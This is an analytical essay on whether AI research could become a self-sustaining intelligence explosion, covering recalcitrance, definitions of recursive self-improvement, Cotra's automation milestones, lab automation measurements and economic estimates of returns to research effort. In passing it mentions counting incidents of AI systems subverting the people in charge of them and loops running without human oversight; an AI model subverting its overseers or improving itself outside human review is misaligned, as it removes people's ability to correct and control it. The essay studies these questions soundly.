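Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. In the simplest case, the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power equals its intelligence.

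Suppose a system's intelligence starts at 100, with a recalcitrance of 2, and we update the figures once a year. In the first year, intelligence rises by 100/2 = 50. In one case, recalcitrance stays at 2. In the other, it rises in proportion to intelligence, reaching 3 when intelligence is 150 and 4 when intelligence is 200.

| Year | Constant recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
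| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 |
| 3 | 338 | 250 |
| 5 | 759 | 350 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 600 |

Growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises just enough to offset each gain in ability, the system adds 50 units every year.

Nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. We can calculate it afterwards by dividing effort by gain, but then the equation fits every possible history. Any slowdown in progress can be explained by a rise in recalcitrance, and any speedup by more effort or a fall in recalcitrance. To make a prediction, we need an independent way to estimate recalcitrance in advance.

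In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall asked how far an agent that reasons by the rules of probability could improve at prediction, a narrower ability than intelligence, by modifying only itself. He found important limits, since the quality of a prediction depends on data as well as reasoning. For example, after 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the standard error in an estimate of its bias is about five percentage points. More intelligence won't reduce that error much, but 10,000 tosses would bring it down to half a point. Benthall concluded that fears of runaway self-modification were misplaced and that policy should look at who can collect and store data.

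His argument gives recalcitrance some content, but only for a system that doesn't gather more data. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument, which treated self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program. He wrote that one can prove such growth is very slow, but that the proof doesn't apply to an AI that isn't isolated. An AI that runs experiments can collect new data. Data also isn't always the limit. The rules of chess contain all the information a perfect player needs, and chess programs improved through better search and evaluation. We would probably have to work out recalcitrance separately for each ability, and none of the results would be the recalcitrance of intelligence in general.

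### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption. He takes the hypothesis to be that artificial agents will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim lacks the strong evidence it needs, and he expects diminishing returns and bottlenecks to hinder that growth.

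Diminishing returns are easy to find in existing software. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and then optimizes its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Yudkowsky agrees that this kind of program will never produce an intelligence explosion. Chalmers answers that any single method will stop producing gains, but more intelligent systems will keep finding new methods. The example shows that a program can improve itself and still reach a limit, but it doesn't settle whether a system that invents new methods would reach one too.

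Yudkowsky gives an example of a bottleneck. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. A bun takes one unit of effort to make. The first hot dog also takes one, the second takes two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals then take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. If a machine made buns without any effort, 54 units still wouldn't produce a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Research could get stuck in the same way if AI removed the effort of writing code but not of running experiments.

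Yudkowsky's general reply to such obstacles is that an intelligent agent, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for a way round them. It would put its effort into hot dogs or some other food. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that today's bottleneck is permanent, but it doesn't show that a way round exists.

Thorstad's objection about sustained growth seems the hardest to answer. Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability tend to lead to much larger differences in the systems designed. That may well be true of human engineers today, but it is weak evidence about levels of ability that nobody has reached. It supports expecting the pattern to hold for the next round or two of design, while Chalmers's argument requires it to hold for dozens.

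This doesn't show that returns will diminish quickly, and some developers plan for the possibility that they won't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) finds it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. The argument is based on models of economic growth, so it is a reason for precaution and not a measurement of returns.

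### Faster or more intelligent

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a model's successor gives the same answers in half the time, it is twice as fast but not obviously more intelligent. The return on that round of reinvestment is 100% if we measure speed, but may be zero if we measure intelligence.

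In 2010 Chalmers assumed that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, but by 2012 he accepted Hutter's point that the boundary between them is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be many levels beyond us even if its methods were no better than theirs. He suggested distinguishing between running faster and using better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as more intelligence.

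Giving the older system more time can sometimes show whether the new system is only faster or has improved in some other way. If the older system catches up when given ten times as long, the new system's advantage was speed, at least on that task. If it still fails with a thousand times as long, something else has improved.

Hutter also asked whether anyone would notice a speed explosion. Minds would see no change if they and everything around them sped up together. Chalmers replied that some processes would probably stay slow enough to serve as a clock. Calendar time is the obvious clock for AI research, and it is also the one that matters to people outside the laboratory.

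### Neutrons per neutron

The input and output of Fermi's reactor are both neutrons, so k is a pure number, and a k of one means that the reaction just sustains itself. In Yudkowsky's table of evidence above, the input and output never share a unit. For example, one input is programmers' work and its output is Elo points, and it makes no sense to ask whether 500 Elo points are more or less than the work that produced them. So "k is greater than one" has no definite meaning for cognition until we say how to convert the output back into input.

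Yudkowsky comes close to a common unit in his argument about evolution, where he calls reproductive fitness the "common currency". Natural selection trades off brains against immune systems by their effect on fitness. But fitness measures descendants, not intelligence, and he points out that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann had only one child.

We could instead measure a better mind by how many ordinary minds it is worth, but there may be no such number. Yudkowsky claims that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. If he is right, we can't convert chimpanzee-hours into human-hours, and we may not be able to convert human-hours into the hours of a much more intelligent machine. He also thinks that gains in the quality of minds matter more than gains in their number, so the gains most important to his argument are the hardest to express in the same units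 as the inputs.

The same problem affects Bostrom's fraction. In the example with constant recalcitrance, going from 100 to 200 takes 200 units of optimization power for a year, going from 200 to 400 takes 400, and the next doubling takes 800. If we measure intelligence in doublings instead, the same machine's recalcitrance rises steeply. Whether recalcitrance is constant or rising therefore depends on the scale as much as on the world.

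A partial fix is to measure both input and output in hours of skilled human research. Suppose developers put 10,000 hours of work into a model, and in the next round the model does research that would have taken skilled people 12,000 hours. The return is 1.2 hours per hour, a pure number like k. Later returns of 1.1 and then 0.9 would suggest a fizzle, while 1.4 and then 1.7 would suggest the start of an explosion. This method leaves out the cost of compute and can't measure work that people couldn't do in any number of hours, but it would still cover the early rounds. The economists' parameter r avoids the mismatch by comparing percentage changes instead.

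### Putting the remaining questions

The returns concept is closer to Good's idea than a threshold for economic growth is, because it is about cognition that produces cognition. It also requires a particular kind of cause, so a rising curve alone can't satisfy it. However, its supporters disagree about which causes count. Yudkowsky includes an AI that earns money and rents more servers, and on that view a company that spends its AI revenue on chips is already reinvesting. Yampolskiy excludes a system that merely buys more memory of the kind it already has, since that doesn't make it better at improving itself.

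This definition requires each return to exceed the investment, but Yudkowsky's sketch allows the process to take years, months, days or seconds, and neither he nor Bostrom says how many rounds must succeed.

Nobody can measure the returns to AI research precisely enough to distinguish a return slightly above 1 from a return slightly below 1. Finite data should still be enough to distinguish a return of 0.5 from a return of 2, provided that we have agreed on the unit.

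Yudkowsky makes one prediction that could be proved wrong without a precise unit. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow band of cases in between. Today's laboratories don't test this, because people still choose the research directions. If a laboratory removed its researchers from the work and kept its hardware fixed, and its models still improved at a modest, steady pace for five years, that would count against his view and in favour of the combustion he attributes to Hanson.

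## Recursive self-improvement: which loop, and how closed

The loop would be closed if a laboratory removed its human researchers and still produced better models. Some people reserve "recursive self-improvement" for that case, while others already apply it to laboratories where AI helps people with their research. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

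### Three uses of the term

All the uses of "recursive self-improvement" that Whitfill and Cunningham compare involve feedback from models' capabilities to their improvement, but they require different amounts of it. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, requires enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Anthropic requires a system that can do all the work of improving models alone.

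One of these conditions can hold when another does not. Suppose three laboratories have fixed hardware and no new staff, and each new model is better than the last by the same percentage.

| Laboratory | Months to produce each new model | Who does the research | Which senses apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 11, 11, 11 | People with AI help | Any feedback |
| B | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | People with AI help | Any feedback; sustained acceleration |
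| C | 12, 12, 12, 12 | AI alone | Any feedback; closed loop |

Laboratory B's progress keeps accelerating even though it still needs people. Laboratory C runs without people but does not speed up, perhaps because each gain in ability only offsets the greater difficulty of the next step. Whitfill and Cunningham mainly want to forecast capabilities, so they ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which B has but C lacks.

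AI companies don't use the term consistently either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, says we must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Under Anthropic's definition, the system already designs its successor without people, so "without human oversight" is redundant unless oversight is separate from design. It can be, since people could leave all the design to a machine and still inspect each successor before allowing it to run. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes a similar statement from OpenAI, that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", which suggests that OpenAI recognises a less autonomous kind.

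*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's CSET on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes two interpretations of the growing use of AI in laboratories. Some observers see it as evidence that full automation is on its way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both sides agree that laboratories use AI heavily, so further evidence of heavy use won't settle the dispute.

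### What the loop improves

"Self-improvement" also leaves open which part of the system improves. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide an AI agent into a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. They write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is the thing that changes in round k, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it works, and Iₖ is the improver, the procedure that proposes changes and decides which to keep.

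A self-improvement loop can improve a single answer. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, which improves the answer without changing the model. A loop can also improve the software around the model (its harness) or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is then trained on a filtered selection of that reasoning, which changes its weights. POISE works on the training method by proposing and testing new training algorithms. AI can also help design chips, but those gains arrive only after the chips are manufactured, and a software intelligence explosion excludes them by definition.

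All of these can improve while the improver, I, stays the same. Suppose a simple program tries 100 random edits to an agent every week and keeps the best one. The agent's test scores may rise for months even though the program never changes. Liu and colleagues therefore reserve "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which the improver also changes and later rounds use the changed version.

Yampolskiy (2015) similarly distinguished weak from strong recursive self-improvement. Weak self-improvement raises a system's performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) classes virtually all current self-improving systems as weak and finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

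A fair way to test whether an improver has become better is to start the old and new versions from the same agent, with the same budget, and compare what they produce. Comparing the gains in rounds one and five of a single run is less fair, because the easy improvements usually go first and a better improver might then make smaller gains on a harder problem. A system called Hyperagents includes a measure similar to the fairer test. It gives the improver a fixed number of attempts to produce a successor to a starting agent, selects the best attempt using one set of tasks, and measures that attempt's gain over the starting agent on a second set.

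An agent's own score is a poor substitute for such a test. Liu and colleagues cite work on another system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, in which the agents with the best current scores did not always have the best descendants.

### Research agents that improve research agents

The company Weco published an experiment of this kind on 14 July 2026. According to AI Engineer's profile of the company, its research agent, AIDE, treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of candidate programs, running experiments on them and then reusing and refining the promising ones. The new system, AIDE², adds an outer loop that rewrites the research agent and selects improvements under a fixed evaluation budget. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the system ran for eight days without human help and ended with an agent that beat one that experts had hand-tuned for two years.

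This is good evidence that AI can improve a research agent. However, the comparison of eight days with two years counts only calendar time and leaves out the cost of the computing. The outer improver (I in the equation above) also stayed fixed throughout the main run while X improved.

Weco tested the improver separately. It compared the original improver with one of the newly discovered research agents in the same role, starting both from the same inner agent and giving each three runs of 50 steps. The two sets of runs finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, which Liu and colleagues call inconclusive. With only three runs each, the test could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

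An experiment with a system called MetaRSI-v1 found a clearer difference. This system updates its data, harness and model over several rounds, which its developers call terms, and can also update the policies that govern those changes. The second term, run from the same starting point and with matched budgets, gave these results, along with the totals for all five:

| | Updated improver | Improver left alone |
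|---|---|---|
| Gain in second term | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Total gain over five terms | 26.2 points | 20.7 points |
| Average gain per term | 5.2 points | 4.1 points |

In the second term, the updated improver gained almost 50% more than the one that wasn't updated, which is some evidence that the ability to improve had increased. But gains per term declined on both paths. If that decline continued, the process would look more like Yudkowsky's fizzle than his explosion, even though it satisfies a strict definition of recursive self-improvement.

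The advantage may be smaller once the resources used to update the improver are included, since the developers counted them separately. Points may also be the wrong scale for measuring gains. On a 100-point test, an agent that halves its errors every round might go from 50 to 75 to 87.5, so its gains in points would shrink even though its errors fell by the same proportion each time.

The choice of test can also limit the loop. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that an agent which edits its own code usually slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its collaborators try to avoid this ceiling by letting the evaluator evolve alongside the agent, but scores could then rise merely because the evaluator has become more lenient. Liu and colleagues stress that such cases need an independent standard.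 If people have to supply that standard, they are still part of the loop, even if they write none of the code.

### What happens if the people leave

Cotra defines a closed loop as "full automation of AI R&D", meaning that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold pretty arbitrary and adds three milestones that don't depend on it.

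The first stage is adequacy, when AI can make at least some progress with no people. The second is parity, when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. The third is supremacy, when removing the people would speed progress up. The invented figures below show how the stages differ for a laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AIs.

| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
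|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Full automation | 80 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm on their own. Agriculture therefore hasn't reached adequacy, even though it depends heavily on machines.

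Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. A laboratory could close the loop in software while its hardware still depended on thousands of people. In 2026 she thought AI research was probably short of adequacy, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn it was already there. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year.

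A laboratory could fairly easily test the effect of removing AI by taking it away from randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their work with that of the other teams. Removing the people is much harder, and a short trial could mislead, because the agents might spend the first week carrying out plans that people had made. Cotra expects that today's agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She also points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI as soon as it became barely adequate, so the first milestone could pass unnoticed.

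Smaller trials are possible, and Anthropic published one in April 2026. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is something like adequacy on one well-defined problem. A test of adequacy for the whole field would also have to let the agents decide what to work on next.

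### Automation levels and other indicators

Companies can report how much of the research work AI does without having to remove people from that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates how far AI has automated 378 categories of research work. By August, AI was doing 26% of this work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

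The ratings use a scale from 0 to 5 from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI wanted something similar for AI research because the usual forecasts extrapolate whatever is easy to measure. Its staff listed more than sixty tasks, drawn from the literature and brainstorming, and rated each by how much they thought current AI automates it. Each rating is therefore a judgement about a kind of task, and careful raters could disagree.

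The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large to attribute only to how the categories were rated, but the percentage of categories doesn't measure how close the loop is to closing. If AI took over every category except choosing what to research, the score would be 99.7% (377 of 378), and research might still stop without people.

People may also supervise agents less for either of two reasons: the agents have become more reliable, or people lack the time to supervise more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were building tools to monitor the agents. This shortage of attention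 could somewhat increase the share of loosely supervised work even if the agents stopped improving.

No single number avoids problems of this kind, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes a set of indicators that can make up for one another's weaknesses. They include how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital (such as computers) rather than labour. The paper also suggests counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people in charge of them, which bears on whether oversight is keeping up.

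Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff, so capital's share is 80%. If that share rises to 90%, AI may have replaced some of the staff, or the company may simply have paid for a larger training run. Records of how researchers use their time would help show which happened. If they used to spend half their week writing code and now spend it reviewing code written by agents, automation is the more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside organisations collect such data, and acknowledge that some of it may be too sensitive to share with anyone except governments or auditors.

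### From delegated tasks to an explosion

Anthropic's automation chart led to speculation about an intelligence explosion, and Narayanan wrote his September note in response. He distinguishes six things: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argues that evidence of one isn't evidence of the next.

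The step from delegation to automation is the easiest to check. Someone who delegates a task may still have to correct the result, so a laboratory can track this step by counting corrections. Anthropic reports that, over a year, its staff had to correct or take over from Claude less and less. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged which attempts succeeded, so it would be useful for people to check a sample of its judgments.

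Narayanan is more sceptical that automating tasks will lead to automating a whole process. He expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, and people to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. Anthropic answers that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A judge that could see how the session ended rated the model's choice better than the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026.

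The 64% result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative, since both faced the same kind of test. It supports Anthropic's view that judgement can improve like other skills, but choosing the next step in an experiment is much easier than choosing a research programme. A long trial without people would test Narayanan's prediction directly.

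Even if AI automates research, progress may not speed up to match. Narayanan's precedent is software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much their users have gained. He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole slows down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* also warns that making research labour five times faster won't necessarily make AI progress five times faster, since labour is only one part of research.

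Narayanan thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. This is a serious problem for science in general, but less so for AI research, where we can measure how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. Some evidence on this step already exists. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers, not because it was working autonomously.

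That estimate also shows that Narayanan's six things don't have to arrive in order, because progress at Anthropic sped up before anyone had automated the whole process. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. Laboratory B in the first table is an extreme case of such acceleration.

Controlled comparisons like those with AIDE² and MetaRSI-v1 could show that faster progress has become recursive self-improvement, at least in the sense of producing a better improver. The last step, to an explosion, is the hardest to establish in advance. Narayanan expects bottlenecks outside the loop to prevent it. Gains declined over five terms of MetaRSI-v1, which fits his view, but that is one small system, and gains might hold up for longer at a larger laboratory. To find out, we would have to watch many rounds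 at such a laboratory with its hardware fixed.

### A closed loop as the definition

An intelligence explosion could be defined as a closed loop, with closure measured by how much progress a laboratory would lose without its people. This definition identifies the cause better than any growth curve does. A laboratory can't meet it by buying chips or hiring researchers, because the test measures how much progress would remain without the researchers.

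We would have to say which people to remove. Removing only a laboratory's research staff leaves the workers who build its chips and run its power plants, and perhaps outside contractors who write practice problems for its models. We would also have to say how long the laboratory must run without the people removed. A year would be reasonable, since that is long enough for the agents to use up any plans that people left behind.

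Cotra's three milestones don't depend on the scale used to measure progress, because they require knowing only whether there is any progress, or which of two situations has more of it. Her 25% threshold does depend on the scale, so it needs an agreed unit before anyone applies it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency would rise 32-fold in a year with people and 16-fold without them. Progress falls by 20% if it is counted in doublings (from five to four), which makes the loop closed, but by half if it is counted as a multiple, which makes the loop open.

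Measurement error matters less for the milestones than for the threshold. A trial could easily distinguish a laboratory that halts without people from one that keeps most of its pace, but it would need very good data to distinguish a loss of 24% from one of 26%. Parity is equally hard to judge when the two losses are close. The main obstacle is that companies have little reason to run a year-long trial, so outsiders will probably have to rely on short trials and indirect indicators for some time.

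The definition covers only part of Good's idea: it requires machines to take over the work of improving machines, but not that they soon far surpass people. Laboratory C would count as an explosion even though it is no faster than it was with people, and laboratory B would not count however fast it became. Closure can therefore describe the cause of an explosion, but a definition would still need a separate condition for speed.

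Defining an intelligence explosion by a fully closed loop may be more useful in law. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that a fully closed loop is a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds for compute or superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a person approves each new model, which doesn't require measuring intelligence. But a company could satisfy a rule requiring this approval by employing someone to approve everything. Cotra's test would detect this, because progress would hardly slow if that person left.

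## Returns to research effort as a single number

Laboratory C closed the loop, but its progress did not speed up. Whether progress at an automated laboratory speeds up depends on how much adding researchers accelerates research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists combine the two in one number, r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model, progress at a fully automated laboratory with fixed hardware speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

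### From Jones's equation to r

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe growth in the productivity of whole economies:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers, because they repeat some of each other's work or wait for each other's results.

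The difficulty parameter, β, is easier to understand if we divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it to 71% of its previous value. In both cases a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate. This is common in other fields, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples.

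Now let AI do all the research. The laboratory has a fixed amount of compute, C, for running automated researchers. If better software halves the compute that each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many. So L = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ(C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δC^λ is constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. If r equals 1, the extra automated researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential.

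This condition doesn't depend on the amount of hardware, C. Doubling C multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which could matter a great deal to a company in a race, but it doesn't change whether growth accelerates. This result comes from leaving the compute that experiments need out of the model, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage of that compute would slow progress.

### Ten doublings

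Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| First doubling (months) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second doubling | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
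| Fifth doubling | 2.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| All ten doublings | 23 | 40 | 98 |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. That takes just under two years if r is 1.25 and more than eight years if r is 0.8.

However, the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so r, which is their ratio, doesn't determine it alone. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three fields of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from their doubling time of 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. By then the laboratory makes as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace.

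A λ of 1.40 is odd, since it means that ten times as many researchers make 25 times as much progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. That is still fast, but it is six months longer, and the difference comes entirely from λ, which cannot be determined from r alone.

### Estimating r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by another. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, then L^λ A^(−β) must be constant. This requires the growth rate of labour times λ to equal the growth rate of efficiency times β, so

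r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if research effort doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

They point out that the formula is exact only when growth is steady. Their equations imply that the ratio is lower than the true r when efficiency growth is speeding up, and higher when it is slowing down. An intelligence explosion would by its nature make growth unsteady, so this method would be least reliable when people most wanted an answer.

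In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested the shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They measured research effort as the number of tests of proposed changes that the program's testing platform completed each day, and converted gains in Elo rating into savings in computing time. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4.

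They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 observations of the program's strength, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was only 0.83. With that r, effort growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. If the fit is right, the shortcut treated a temporary pace of 55% as permanent.

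The chess result also shows how much λ matters. If an automated laboratory had Stockfish's λ and β and its first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 53 months. In the table above, ten doublings took longer, 98 months at an r of 0.8, mostly because λ was 1.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately. When research effort and output both rise smoothly, researchers can estimate their ratio but little else. Erdil and colleagues show this with American productivity from 1948 to 2014, which has a correlation of 0.974 with the number of researchers. For separating λ from β, the 67 annual figures are only about as informative as three independent ones. The data couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. AI's inputs have also grown smoothly together, so the historical record may be better evidence about whether an automated loop would accelerate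 than about how quickly.

Most fields of software have no record as detailed as Stockfish's. For each of four such fields, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of efficiency growth and counts of the people who had published papers in it. They used Bayesian inference, starting from a very wide range of values for r (90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5) and narrowing it with the field's single growth rate. Ho and Whitfill later used counts of paper authors in a similar way for language models.

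### The published estimates

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Equation fitted to detailed records |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Bayesian, counting authors |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Bayesian, counting authors |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Bayesian, counting authors |
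| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Bayesian, counting authors |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Past data, adjusted by judgement |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None | 1–4 | Ratio of growth rates |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | 1 | None | Ratio of growth rates |

These ranges don't all mean the same thing. For chess, Erdil and colleagues give only a standard error of 0.15, so the table shows the 95% interval that follows if the errors are normally distributed. The Bayesian ranges are 90% intervals. Eth and Davidson's range, from their report for Forethought, is a spread across fields rather than a margin of error.

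*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Davidson and Houlden's range as an estimate for computer vision, alongside a new estimate of 1.07. But Davidson and Houlden had already adjusted their range for a shortage of experimental compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their r is λα/β, where α is how strongly research depends on labour rather than compute. If α is 0.5, an unadjusted r of 2 becomes 1. Averaging their figure with the others, or applying the compute adjustment to it again, would therefore be a mistake.

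The choice of input can also move an estimate across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 for language models by counting authors of papers. They also tried OpenAI's staff and compute as the input, and those growth rates give a ratio of about 0.96. Neither input is clearly right, because a count of authors includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model, and one company's inputs leave out the academics whose ideas it uses. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, and faster input growth means a lower r.

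The link between effort and progress may also come partly from progress attracting effort, since researchers tend to join a field when it looks promising. Economists usually handle this problem by finding something that changes effort without affecting progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for chess and didn't find a suitable one.

### Compute grew at the same time

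A more serious problem is that nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually measure how much AI capability has risen, estimate how much of the rise extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. This method works only if algorithms and compute contribute separately.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they don't:

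capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Both start at 1, so capability is 1. After some years both have risen to 10 and capability is 100. Compute grew tenfold, so the usual method attributes the other tenfold gain to algorithms and gives a high estimate of r. Then the laboratory automates its research and stops buying chips. Its AI researchers raise A to 1,000, but the smaller of A and T is still 10, so capability stays at 100 until the laboratory adds compute.

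Real algorithms are less extreme, but some, including the transformer design behind today's language models, work much better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the measured rate of progress depends on the model size used as a baseline. They estimate progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

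*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets this finding as a change in the exponent of the scaling law, the equation that relates a model's performance to its compute. Suppose performance depends on compute raised to the power 0.050, and a new algorithm raises the power to 0.055. The algorithm then has the same effect as multiplying compute by some factor. That factor is about three times larger for a developer with 100,000 times as much compute, so no single number describes how much more efficient the algorithm is.

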